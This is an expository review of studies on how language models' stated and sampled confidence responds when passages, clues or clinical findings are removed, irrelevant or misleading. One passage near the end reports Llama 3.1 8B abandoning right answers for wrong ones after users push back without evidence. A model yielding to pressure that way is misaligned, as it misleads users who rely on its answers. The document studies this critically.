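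$$T=\bar U+\Bigl(1+\frac1m\Bigr)B,$$

where $\bar U$ is the average variance within a completed data set and $B$ is the variance between their results. The more information is missing, the more the results should differ, and the larger $B$ should be.

Van Buuren treats each sampled answer as the result of one completed data set, as if the model had filled in the missing text and then answered from it. Under this analogy, answers should become more varied as the passage gets shorter. This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that gpt-4o-mini fills in the missing sentences. The variety also depends on the sampling temperature. Van Buuren used 0.7, which makes a model produce its more likely words more often than its probabilities imply.

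Answers in words have no variance, so van Buuren measures their variety by *entropy*. If $p_k$ is the share of the samples that give answer $k$,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

Van Buuren reports results for a question about the theme of Super Bowl 50, asked with and without its passage. With the passage, all ten sampled answers were "golden anniversary", so sampling agreement was 1 and entropy was 0. Without it, agreement was 0.4 and entropy was about 1.33. Ten samples would give these values if they contained four different answers, occurring 4, 2, 2 and 2 times. The most common answer would then make up 0.4 of the samples, and the entropy would be −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2).

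Entropy reflects all the answers, while agreement counts only the most common one. If the ten samples had split 4-4-2, agreement would still be 0.4, but entropy would be 1.05. With four identical answers and six others that each occur once, entropy would be 1.75. When one answer dominates, entropy varies much less for a given level of agreement. An agreement of 0.9 requires a 9-1 split, which has an entropy of 0.33.

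### Agreement on wrong answers

On the 148 questions that van Buuren calls context-sensitive, the model was right only 5% of the time without the passage, but its average agreement was 0.52. With the whole passage, accuracy and agreement must both have been 1, because van Buuren kept only questions on which the ten answers had an entropy of at most 0.05, which requires all ten to match. Removing the passage therefore lowered accuracy by 0.95 and agreement by 0.48.

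Part of the remaining agreement comes from sampling only ten answers. A model that gave four answers equal probability would have a true top probability of 0.25. But in ten samples, some answer nearly always comes up more often by chance, and the most common one would have an average share of 0.42.

Van Buuren's selection of questions also shaped the result. Van Buuren counted a question as context-sensitive only if removing the passage lowered accuracy by at least 0.6, to 0.4 or less, and entropy without the passage was at least 0.5. High entropy on these questions is therefore partly guaranteed, as van Buuren acknowledges. The entropy minimum also caps agreement at 0.8, which excludes the questions on which agreement would have been most misleading.

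The full sample of 400 includes those questions. Van Buuren describes three ways the model behaved without the passage on questions it answered correctly with the passage.

| Behaviour without the passage | Share of questions | Example | Agreement in the example | Entropy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised: the same right answer every time | 13.5% | Which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? | 1.0 | 0 |
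| Consistently wrong: the same wrong answer every time | 10.2% | What does AFC stand for? | 1.0 | 0 |
| Uncertain: varied answers | 43.8% | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? | 0.4 | 1.33 |

The other 32.5% fit none of these descriptions. On the second question, the model took AFC to mean the Asian Football Confederation instead of the American Football Conference. That reading is sensible without a passage about American football, but an ideal reasoner would have allowed for others.

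Neither entropy nor agreement reveals an error when the model repeats one wrong answer. The model's answers barely varied on the 54 questions in the memorised group and the 41 in the consistently wrong group, so it was wrong on 43% of these 95 questions.

On the full sample, entropy predicted accuracy only slightly better than agreement did. Van Buuren fitted one curve predicting each question's accuracy from its agreement and another predicting it from its entropy. With half the passage left, agreement explained 18.6% of the variation in accuracy between questions and entropy explained 24.3%, a gap of 0.057 in $R^2$. With 30% or 10% left, the gap was 0.037. Van Buuren gives no confidence intervals for these gaps, and both measures leave most of the variation unexplained.

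Entropy also can't directly replace confidence. It rose as accuracy fell, but a user can't tell from an entropy of 1.33 how likely an answer is to be right until someone fits a curve to questions with known answers. The $R^2$ comparison used such a curve for each measure, and the two values were fairly close.

### How much uncertainty the passage resolves

Van Buuren also proposes a *resolution ratio*, which compares the entropy $H$ with a given piece of text to the entropy $H_0$ without any:

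$$\rho_R=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H)}{H_0}.$$

The ratio is defined as zero if $H_0$ is zero. If half the passage had reduced the Super Bowl answers to two equally common ones, entropy would have fallen from 1.33 to 0.69, giving a ratio of 0.48. In the full sample, the whole passage removed about 80% of the entropy on average.

The ratio is easy to compute, since it requires only two sets of answers and no access to the model's probabilities. But it measures how far the text narrows the answers, and a misleading text can narrow them to a wrong one. It also fails to detect useful text when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer without it. On the AFC question, the passage raised accuracy from 0 to 1, but the ratio is zero because the answers didn't vary before the passage was added.

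Cutting a passage from the end removes evidence unevenly. The first 10% may be enough, or even the first 90% may be useless, depending on whether the answer is in the first sentence or the last. The smooth average curves could therefore hide an abrupt change on each question. Van Buuren tested one model on one collection of short factual questions and did not ask it to state its confidence.

### Half the evidence, or the wrong evidence

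In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) did ask models to state their confidence. The paper, published at the language-processing conference NAACL, tests GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced. The questions come from SciQ (school science), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (maths word problems). Each question comes with a text that supports the right answer; for GSM8K, the text is a worked solution.

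The experimenters altered the texts in several ways. Incomplete evidence leaves out about half the sentences, irrelevant evidence is the text for a different question from the same collection, and conflicting evidence replaces every sentence with one that contradicts it. The table gives average stated confidence first, then accuracy. The GPT-4o figures come from only 200 questions per collection.

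| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-4o, SciQ | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-4o, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, complete | 0.943 / 0.841 | 0.986 / 0.915 | 0.998 / 0.951 | 0.991 / 0.970 |
| True, incomplete | 0.928 / 0.770 | 0.948 / 0.820 | 0.960 / 0.666 | 0.960 / 0.774 |
| None | 0.851 / 0.670 | 0.925 / 0.730 | 0.740 / 0.078 | 0.924 / 0.240 |
| Irrelevant | 0.714 / 0.530 | 0.861 / 0.700 | 0.765 / 0.066 | 0.890 / 0.195 |
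| Conflicting | 0.827 / 0.572 | 0.875 / 0.675 | 0.931 / 0.023 | 0.883 / 0.165 |

True evidence raised confidence in both models on all three collections, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow this part of Bayesian reasoning. The results support this only for the direction of the change, because confidence fell much less than accuracy when evidence was removed. Removing the worked solutions to the maths problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.73 and its stated confidence by 0.067. Removing half of each solution lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 0.285 and its confidence by only 0.038. The gap was smaller on the science questions, where removing all the evidence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.185 and its confidence by 0.061.

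Irrelevant text should leave a model's confidence where it was without any text, and Kim and colleagues count its fall as a departure from Bayesian reasoning. But on the science questions GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.14 and its confidence by 0.137, so the lower confidence was appropriate given the lower accuracy. An ideal reasoner would not have become less accurate in the first place. When Kim and colleagues took the irrelevant texts from a different collection, so that a science question might come with a maths solution, confidence and accuracy moved back towards their values without evidence. This suggests that text from the same field distracts the models more.

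The worst result came from conflicting evidence. When GPT-3.5 was given false solutions to maths problems, its stated confidence rose from 0.740 to 0.931, although only 2.3% of its answers were right. Across the collections, only GPT-4o lowered its stated confidence by a statistically significant amount.

This doesn't quite test whether contrary evidence lowers belief, because the model may change its answer. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model is given a text with the false claim that animal cells use chloroplasts to get energy from food, and it answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. That is its confidence in a new answer, which the text supports. To test disconfirmation, an experimenter would have to compare the model's confidence in its original answer before and after it is given the conflicting text.

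In a separate test, the texts all contained the right answer but attributed it to sources or methods of varying reliability, such as a respected authority or an anonymous post. Stated confidence and sampling agreement were higher with the more reliable versions, but token-probability confidence was not.

### Retrieved passages without the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The passages may be about the right subject without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. The answer need not be true, so someone can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

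Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about what country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer it, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, so they used it to label contexts from three public collections of questions.

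Adding retrieved passages made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop was appropriate, because many passages contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

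The models were also right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these answers. Others were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, or combined a fragment of the text with something learned in training. A system that declined all such questions would lose many correct answers.

Joren and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence already reflects the missing information. They predicted errors from the model's own estimate of being right, first alone and then together with a label for whether the context was sufficient. If the estimate had fully reflected what was missing, the label would have added nothing. When the system answered only the questions it rated safest, adding the label raised accuracy on those questions by more than 10 percentage points for Google's Gemma 27B on HotpotQA. For Gemini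 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The label added nothing for Gemma on Musique, a harder collection where the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

### More text without more evidence

Two later studies controlled the passages more closely. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025, AAAI 2026 conference), Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested open models of about 7 billion parameters, using Llama for English questions and Qwen for Chinese ones. They chose unhelpful passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on a collection called RGB.

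| | No passages | Ten unhelpful | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sampling agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Llama, stated confidence | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, sampling agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Qwen, stated confidence | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

One helpful passage among ten greatly improved the scores for agreement. Much of this improvement is probably due to accuracy, since any measure that stays high scores well when nearly all the answers are right. With only unhelpful passages, the scores for agreement were worse than with no passages, but the scores for stated confidence were better, and much better for Llama. However, these scores leave out every question a model declined, which alone can improve a score, as it could in Borszukovszki and colleagues' test with damaged photographs.

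Given only unhelpful passages, the models declined to answer more often, including on questions they could answer correctly from memory. When they did answer, they were strongly overconfident. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models decline less often, but their experiment used different models and many of its passages contained the answer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

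In the preprint *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the helpful passage and added two others. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. Average stated confidence rose whether the added passages were on the subject but unhelpful or on unrelated subjects. The evidence for the answer had not changed, so the extra text alone raised confidence. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, but the models' calibration worsened most.

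This differs from the drop Kim and colleagues found with irrelevant text, but they replaced the helpful text with it instead of adding it alongside. Liu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary search results, which might not include a helpful passage. They found average calibration errors (ECE) between 0.41 and 0.58 across the models and two search methods.

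### Reading logits as amounts of evidence

Ma and colleagues proposed using the size of the logits, which might reveal missing text when softmax probabilities do not. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Medina and Chawla applied this proposal to three open models given different passages. They take the $K$ largest logits at each step and treat each one, $a_k$, as a count of evidence for its token. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the token probabilities themselves are. Larger counts reduce this uncertainty, just as a million draws from an urn give a more precise estimate of its contents than two draws.

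The amount of evidence determines what they call epistemic uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

A second measure, aleatoric uncertainty, depends mainly on how evenly the evidence is divided. With $a_0$ for the sum of the counts and $\psi$ for the digamma function, it is

$$\mathrm{AU}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{a_0}\bigl(\psi(a_k+1)-\psi(a_0+1)\bigr).$$

If two tokens have logits of 10 each, softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. It does the same if both logits are 30. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is also nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.67 and 0.68, but epistemic uncertainty (EU) falls from 0.09 to 0.03. EU can therefore show whether two equally likely tokens have little or much evidence behind them.

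The paper illustrates this with Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the question of who is president of the United States. Without a passage, the model began its answer with "Joe", and the five logits shown add up to 107.15, which gives an EU of 5/(107.15 + 5), or 0.045. When a passage named a fictitious Oliver Trump as the winner of the 2024 election, the model adopted the false name. The logits then added up to 144.65, and EU fell to 0.033. When the added text only told the model to think about who had won, the reply was cautious, the sum was 93.46 and EU was 0.051.

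In the main experiment, the models answered each question 15 times without a passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the misleading passages. On questions where a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, EU was higher without the passage than with it, as it should be if it measures missing evidence. This held for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, a model built mainly for Arabic.

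But EU was also low when a misleading passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones. The result was most extreme for Gemma3-12B, whose uncertainty was tightly concentrated near the bottom of the scale. This makes sense if EU measures the amount of evidence, because a false passage that names an answer is still evidence for that answer. Low EU therefore can't show that the evidence is true.

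The scale of EU is also questionable, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. In the example without a passage, adding 10 to every token's logit would leave the model's answers just as likely but reduce EU from 0.045 to 0.031, below the value with the false passage. EU is comparable between prompts only if training fixes the overall level of the logits, which the probabilities alone don't determine.

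In a separate test of error detection, Zhou, Medina and Chawla compared a logit-based score, which combines EU and AU, to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Across three question sets and the same three models, the logit-based score had a higher AUROC in three of the nine combinations, nearly tied in one, and did worse in the other five.

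## Clues given one at a time

In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (*Findings of ACL 2026*), Zhang, Yang and colleagues give a model one clue after another about a hidden answer and measure its confidence in its current guess at every step. This adds evidence, whereas the experiments with shortened passages take it away. The study covers four open models from 2024, all of which have newer successors: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

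### Guessing games and quiz questions

Two of the four tests are guessing games. In 20Q, the hidden answer is a thing and the clues are answers to yes/no questions. In GUESS, the answer is a city and the questions are open-ended. In one game of GUESS, the first four clues are that the city is in Asia, is inland, is tropical and is in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor in Indonesia, though other cities fit these clues.

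Language models wrote the games in advance. One model, the Hinter, had the answer and gave a useful clue at each turn. Another, the Guesser, made a guess and noted whether other answers were still plausible. The game ended when the Guesser was right and found no other plausible answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded the games that did not end this way. They kept 1,848 turns of 20Q, covering 226 things, and 1,625 turns of GUESS, covering 223 cities.

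Every model received the same clues in the same order, so no model could gain an advantage by asking better questions. The design doesn't test whether a model would have asked for the right clue or stopped at the right time. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measures those skills separately from whether the final answer is right.

The other two tests, GRACE and TRICKME, consist of quiz questions that each give a series of clues, from obscure to easy. One GRACE question starts with albums by musicians who share a surname and ends by asking for the surname of the saxophonist behind *Giant Steps* (Coltrane). Unlike in the guessing games, someone who knows enough can work out the answer from the first clue.

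Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) had experts write the 243 questions in *GRACE* while watching guesses from GPT-3.5, and encouraged them to include early clues that led the model to a confident wrong answer. *GRACE* therefore contains more such clues than an ordinary quiz, and models may look more overconfident on it than they usually are. The researchers also surveyed fifteen quiz players, who wrote down a guess after each clue and noted whether they would buzz in with it. When their guess was right, the players became more likely to buzz in as they saw more clues, while language models became less likely to.

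### InfoECE and Kendall's tau

Ordinary ECE sorts answers by confidence. Zhang and colleagues sort them by how much of the dialogue the model has seen, so that turn 2 of 4 goes with turn 5 of 10. With $B$ bins, and with $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ for the accuracy and mean confidence in bin $b$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{InfoECE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

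InfoECE compares confidence with accuracy at each level of evidence, which ordinary ECE does not. The constant confidence of 0.62 on clear and blank images had an ECE of zero, but its InfoECE would be 0.37. Errors within a level can still cancel, so a model gets a perfect score if its confidence at each level is constant and equals the accuracy there.

Kendall's tau measures whether confidence rises. For a dialogue of $L$ turns, the experimenter takes every pair of turns and counts the pairs in which the later confidence is higher ($N_{\mathrm{up}}$) and those in which it is lower ($N_{\mathrm{down}}$):

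$$\tau=\frac{N_{\mathrm{up}}-N_{\mathrm{down}}}{L(L-1)/2}.$$

Suppose a model's confidence over four turns is 0.60, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95. Confidence falls in one of the six pairs of turns, from 0.60 to 0.40, and rises in the other five, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means confidence rose at every step.

Tau does not measure the size of the changes. Confidences of 0.92, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.94 also have a tau of 0.67, even if the model is nearly always wrong. Ties move tau towards zero because they count in the denominator but not in the numerator. A model that states 90% three times and then 95% gets a tau of only 0.5, although its confidence never fell. Such ties are a problem for stated confidence because models often repeat the same round numbers.

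### Being right and having proof

At each turn, the model gives an answer, and every method then estimates confidence in that answer. In two of the methods, the model gives a number from 0 to 100, directly in one and after reasoning about the question in the other. Sampling agreement here is the share of repeated samples that match the answer.

The remaining two methods ask the model a question with two options and use the probability it assigns to the first option. P(TRUE), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. P(SUFFICIENT), which Zhang and colleagues propose, asks whether the information given so far is enough to conclude that the answer must be the proposed one.

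A guess can be right before the clues prove it. In one game of 20Q, the clues are that the hidden thing is human-made, typically found indoors, common in living rooms and larger than a book. A model that guesses "television" is right, but a sofa fits the clues too. Suppose five things fit equally well. An ideal reasoner would give "television" a 0.2 chance of being right, but would be nearly certain that the clues don't prove it. If another clue left two candidates, the chance of being right would rise to 0.5, but the clues still wouldn't prove the answer. The chance that the answer is right and the chance that the clues prove it both reach 1 only when a single candidate is left.

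Someone who has to act on an answer now needs to know how likely it is to be right. In the live contests between people and models that Sung and colleagues held with the GRACE questions, a right answer could gain 10 points and a wrong interruption could lose 5. If we ignore the value of waiting for another clue, answering gains points on average once the chance of being right exceeds one third, long before the clues prove anything. Someone deciding whether to look for more evidence, or who must later justify the answer to others, needs to know whether the clues rule out the alternatives. For example, an investigator with a good hunch about a suspect still has to find out who else fits the description.

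### How the methods compare

The table gives InfoECE and then tau for GUESS, both multiplied by 100. Lower InfoECE and higher tau are better. The first row gives accuracy averaged over all turns, which is low because most turns come before the clues have narrowed the choice to one city.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 14.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 16.1 |
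| Stated confidence | 74.89 / −6.58 | 65.52 / 16.92 | 48.68 / 26.99 | 67.04 / 52.81 |
| Stated after reasoning | 70.28 / 37.84 | 70.16 / 18.24 | 71.84 / 56.01 | 64.63 / 79.00 |
| Sampling agreement | 38.14 / 9.43 | 56.88 / 2.59 | 50.53 / 36.10 | 68.93 / 12.52 |
| P(TRUE) | 67.08 / 19.91 | 79.97 / 3.29 | 37.86 / 22.04 | 57.56 / 54.87 |
| P(SUFFICIENT) | 35.17 / 68.51 | 5.27 / 81.51 | 26.63 / 51.44 | 28.32 / 83.76 |

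The 8-billion-parameter Llama stated a confidence of nearly 90% on average but was right about 15% of the time, and its confidence fell slightly more often than it rose as clues were added. P(SUFFICIENT) was much better on both measures. A high tau doesn't guarantee accurate confidence. Qwen2.5-72B's stated confidence after reasoning rose fairly steadily with the clues, with a tau of 79, but was about 65 points too high.

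P(SUFFICIENT) had the lowest InfoECE in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and test. Sampling agreement had the lowest in five, four of them on the quiz questions. For Llama 8B on GRACE, sampling agreement had an InfoECE of 10.57, compared with 23.77 for P(SUFFICIENT) and 51.00 for stated confidence. P(TRUE) had the lowest in the other two combinations, both with Qwen2.5-72B. P(SUFFICIENT) was better calibrated with the larger Llama model than with the smaller one, but not consistently so with the larger Qwen model. On 20Q, its InfoECE fell from 41.08 to 13.05 from the smaller to the larger Llama model, but rose from 36.64 to 45.86 from the smaller to the larger Qwen model.

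At least one of the published values is probably a mistake. Llama 70B was right on 48% of the turns in GRACE, so its InfoECE would be about 52 if it stated 100% confidence every time. The paper reports an InfoECE of 96.04 for the confidence the model stated after reasoning. A value that high would require confidence to be near 1 when the model was wrong and near 0 when it was right, but this confidence rose as accuracy improved, with a tau of 61.30.

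InfoECE also compares P(SUFFICIENT) with accuracy, although P(SUFFICIENT) is meant to be the probability that the clues prove the answer. On GUESS, the clues were enough about as often, on average, as the models were right. The Guesser accepted the clues as enough only at the end of each game, which is about 14% of turns if there was one game per city, and the models were right on 13% to 19% of turns. On 20Q, the clues were enough on only about 12% of turns, estimated the same way, but the models were right on 25% to 34%. Llama 70B's P(SUFFICIENT) averaged about 35% on 20Q, close to its accuracy of 34% but nearly three times the share of turns on which the clues were enough. It was therefore a fairly good estimate of accuracy, but seems to have overstated how often the clues were enough.

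### Clues that contain nothing

A signal equal to the turn number would have a perfect tau of 1, even though it doesn't depend on the clues. Keeping only the successful games makes this problem worse, because in those games more turns always led towards the answer. No game had a long series of clues that failed to identify the answer, so the games can't test whether confidence stays low at the end of a long, useless conversation.

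Zhang and colleagues replaced a clue with an uninformative exchange, which they call a placebo, to separate the effect of information from the effect of length. One placebo for GUESS is a question about whether the city has people living in it, with the answer yes. One for 20Q is the question "Is it what it is?" The table compares average confidence on GUESS before the clue, after the placebo and after the real clue.

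| | Before | After placebo | After real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(TRUE), Llama 8B | 73.63 | 85.38 | 83.32 |
| P(TRUE), Llama 70B | 88.16 | 88.14 | 95.17 |
| P(TRUE), Qwen 7B | 39.69 | 35.91 | 50.01 |
| P(TRUE), Qwen 72B | 51.98 | 66.59 | 81.25 |
| P(SUFFICIENT), Llama 8B | 44.18 | 45.88 | 54.02 |
| P(SUFFICIENT), Llama 70B | 14.27 | 2.97 | 27.58 |
| P(SUFFICIENT), Qwen 7B | 41.38 | 20.04 | 45.77 |
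| P(SUFFICIENT), Qwen 72B | 64.96 | 53.16 | 51.98 |

P(TRUE) rose by 14.1 points on average after a real clue, but also by 5.6 after a placebo. For Llama 8B, the placebo raised it more than the clue did. Some of the rise in P(TRUE) during these games therefore comes from length alone. The placebo's effect depends on the game. On 20Q, placebos lowered P(TRUE) by 3.9 points on average.

A placebo removes none of the earlier clues, and they support a city just as well after it as before, so an ideal reasoner's confidence would not change. P(SUFFICIENT) usually fell after a placebo, and Zhang and colleagues count this in its favour, as evidence that it penalises useless turns. Llama 70B's drop from 14.27 to 2.97 does show that the probe doesn't simply rise with length, but the drop is still an error.

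In one exception to the general pattern, a real clue lowered Qwen2.5-72B's P(SUFFICIENT) by 13 points, slightly more than a placebo did. This is hard to reconcile with the method's tau of 83.76 for the same model and game. The model's P(SUFFICIENT) after the clue, 51.98, is the same as its P(TRUE) before the clue, so one of the two may be a copying error.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, a later preprint by Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), controls for length more directly. Its questions need three paragraphs to answer, such as one naming an author, one giving the author's birthplace and one naming that town's mayor. The researchers always show three paragraphs, replacing any they withhold with related but unhelpful ones. They asked three Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 whether the available information was enough for the model to answer correctly.

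Without special training, this confidence rose with each useful paragraph, even when the decisive one was missing. With the first two paragraphs of a chain, confidence was 0.71, but the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. The total number of paragraphs stayed the same, so length can't explain the rise. The model seems to have responded to the amount of relevant text, which is more closely related to the evidence than the number of turns is but doesn't show whether the chain is complete.

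### The same clues in a summary

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model summarize the clues in one or two sentences, then gave the models this summary instead of the dialogue. Accuracy hardly changed. On 20Q, it went from 24.95% to 27.16% for Llama 8B and from 33.87% to 32.31% for Llama 70B. The summaries seem to have kept most of the useful information, so confidence should have stayed about the same too.

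P(SUFFICIENT) fell sharply instead. On 20Q, it dropped from 63.13 to 13.23 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.80 to 15.30 for Llama 70B. Stated confidence on GUESS fell from 87.33 to 72.82 for Llama 8B but rose from 80.63 to 87.65 for Llama 70B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that P(SUFFICIENT) relies on the turn-by-turn structure of a dialogue. If so, a threshold chosen for conversations would fail in the many systems that shorten old conversations to save space.

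They also conclude that summaries make P(SUFFICIENT) worse calibrated in smaller models and better calibrated in larger ones. However, the appendix behind this claim appears to swap the two Llama models. For dialogues on GUESS, it gives an InfoECE of 3.82 for Llama 8B and 34.70 for Llama 70B, while the main results give 35.17 and 5.27. The main results fit the average confidences in the placebo test, so the appendix is probably mislabeled.

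Swapping them back reverses the conclusion for Llama. With summaries, the small model improves from 34.70 to 6.16 and the large one worsens from 3.82 to 9.41. Both results then fit a simpler explanation, that summaries lower P(SUFFICIENT), which helps if it was too high and hurts if it was about right. Qwen2.5-72B, whose P(SUFFICIENT) was too high on GUESS, also improves, from 27.51 to 2.55.

### Should confidence rise with every clue?

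Zhang and colleagues say that confidence should typically rise with each useful clue. An ideal reasoner's confidence does rise on average, but it should fall when a clue refutes the current guess. The made-up run of 0.60, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95 could come from a model that first favours Chiang Mai, learns that the city is in Indonesia, and then gradually settles on Bogor, in which case its tau of 0.67 would not be a fault. A perfect tau could even be a bad sign if a clue ruled out the model's guess and the model was immediately more confident in a new one. Nobody has worked out what tau an ideal reasoner would get on these games, which would require the probability of every candidate after each clue.

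The researchers avoid part of this problem by also measuring confidence in the true answer at every turn, whatever the model has guessed. A true clue can't rule that answer out. With this measure, the tau of P(SUFFICIENT) for Qwen2.5-72B on GUESS rises from 83.76 to 93.91. They report large gains for all methods, but there are exceptions, such as Llama 70B's stated confidence on GUESS, whose tau falls from 16.92 to −11.16.

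The preprint *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when evidence counts against a fixed claim. Neither of the measures above tests this, and Kim and colleagues' experiment with conflicting texts also left the question open. Models received a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain cell line, then up to 16 related experimental results, and stated a probability that the hypothesis was true. Because the hypothesis stayed the same, a model could not respond to evidence against it by switching to a different answer.

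On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after refuting ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than those in the guessing games. But all the models overreacted. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing each change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, with how much more often the hypothesis then turned out to be true. The worst was Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, whose changes were about eight times too large. With an error that large, a model that moved from 50% to 80% should have moved only to about 54%.

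This differs from the earlier experiments, where confidence changed too little when evidence disappeared. The difference could arise because each experimental result is only weak evidence about the hypothesis, so a model can easily make too much of it, while removing a photograph or passage usually leaves the model almost nothing to go on. A fall in confidence may also be only temporary. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), token-probability confidence dipped and then recovered as evidence accumulated, and the low point depended on the order of the evidence. The paper interprets the dip as a revision of belief.

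All these clues were meant to be informative, but users also push back without offering evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B a question and then replied with a message meant to make it change its answer. On trivia questions, the ECE of its token-probability confidence rose from 6.4% to 26.4% after the message. Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Across three sets of questions, in 23.7% of the cases where confidence rose after the message, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A test that rewards every rise in confidence would count those cases as successes.

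## Medical cases with findings left out

Doctors often have to diagnose patients from incomplete records. A survey of 32 primary-care clinics, cited in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, found missing clinical information in 13.6% of consultations. If a missing test result or a gap in the patient's history makes a diagnostic model less accurate, its confidence should fall to match.

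Two preprints from August 2026 seem to disagree about whether a model's confidence falls when information is missing, but only one took away findings about the patient. In that preprint, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) reports that missing information lowered a model's confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) conclude that confidence is largely insensitive to the loss of clinically meaningful information.

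### Alzheimer's disease or depression

Nazzal generated 45 short fictional cases and asked gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to diagnose each as either an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive impairment related to depression. Each case combined features from a prepared list. For example, gradual decline over years counted towards Alzheimer's, and low mood towards depression. Each feature had a weight hidden from the model, and the sum of the weights set the strength of the evidence.

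The cases covered five levels of evidence, from strong for Alzheimer's through evenly balanced to strong for depression. At each level, the information was clear, conflicting (with cues for both diagnoses) or missing (for instance, no relative's account or cognitive test results). Nazzal wrote three cases for each of the 15 combinations and used three prompts for each case, for a total of 135 trials. The prompts differed in the order and labelling of the two diagnoses. In each trial, the model gave a diagnosis, rated its confidence that it was correct from 0 to 100, and answered yes or no to whether it needed more information.

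In the 108 trials where the evidence favoured one diagnosis, the model was right 93.5% of the time and its average confidence was 78.4%. Nazzal analyses these trials with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of stimulus apart. The theory's measure of sensitivity is

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Here a hit is an Alzheimer's case that the model labels as Alzheimer's, and a false alarm is a depression case that it labels as Alzheimer's. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. The model had 47 hits in 54 trials and no false alarms in the other 54. A false-alarm rate of zero would make $d'$ infinite, so Nazzal applies a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. The rates become 0.864 and 0.009, and $d'$ is 3.46.

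Two other measures concern confidence. AUROC2, another name for error-detection AUROC, was 0.876. Meta-$d'$ is the sensitivity expected of an observer whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its choices and separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's did. It was 1.07, or 31% of the actual $d'$, which suggests that the model's stated confidence reflects only part of the information behind its diagnoses. Nazzal treats this ratio as exploratory because the sample is small. The ratio also depends heavily on the correction, since there were no false alarms.

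Confidence was 5.2 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, after adjustment for the strength of the evidence, the kind of information and the prompt. This estimate rests on seven errors, all of them among the six moderate Alzheimer's cases that had conflicting or missing information.

### Whether five points is enough

Nazzal's main figure for missing information is a 4.8-point fall in confidence, from a regression that compares cases with equally strong evidence. But leaving out findings also weakens the evidence, and the regression accounts for that part of the fall separately. Without this adjustment, average confidence over all 135 trials was 9.7 points lower with missing information than with clear information.

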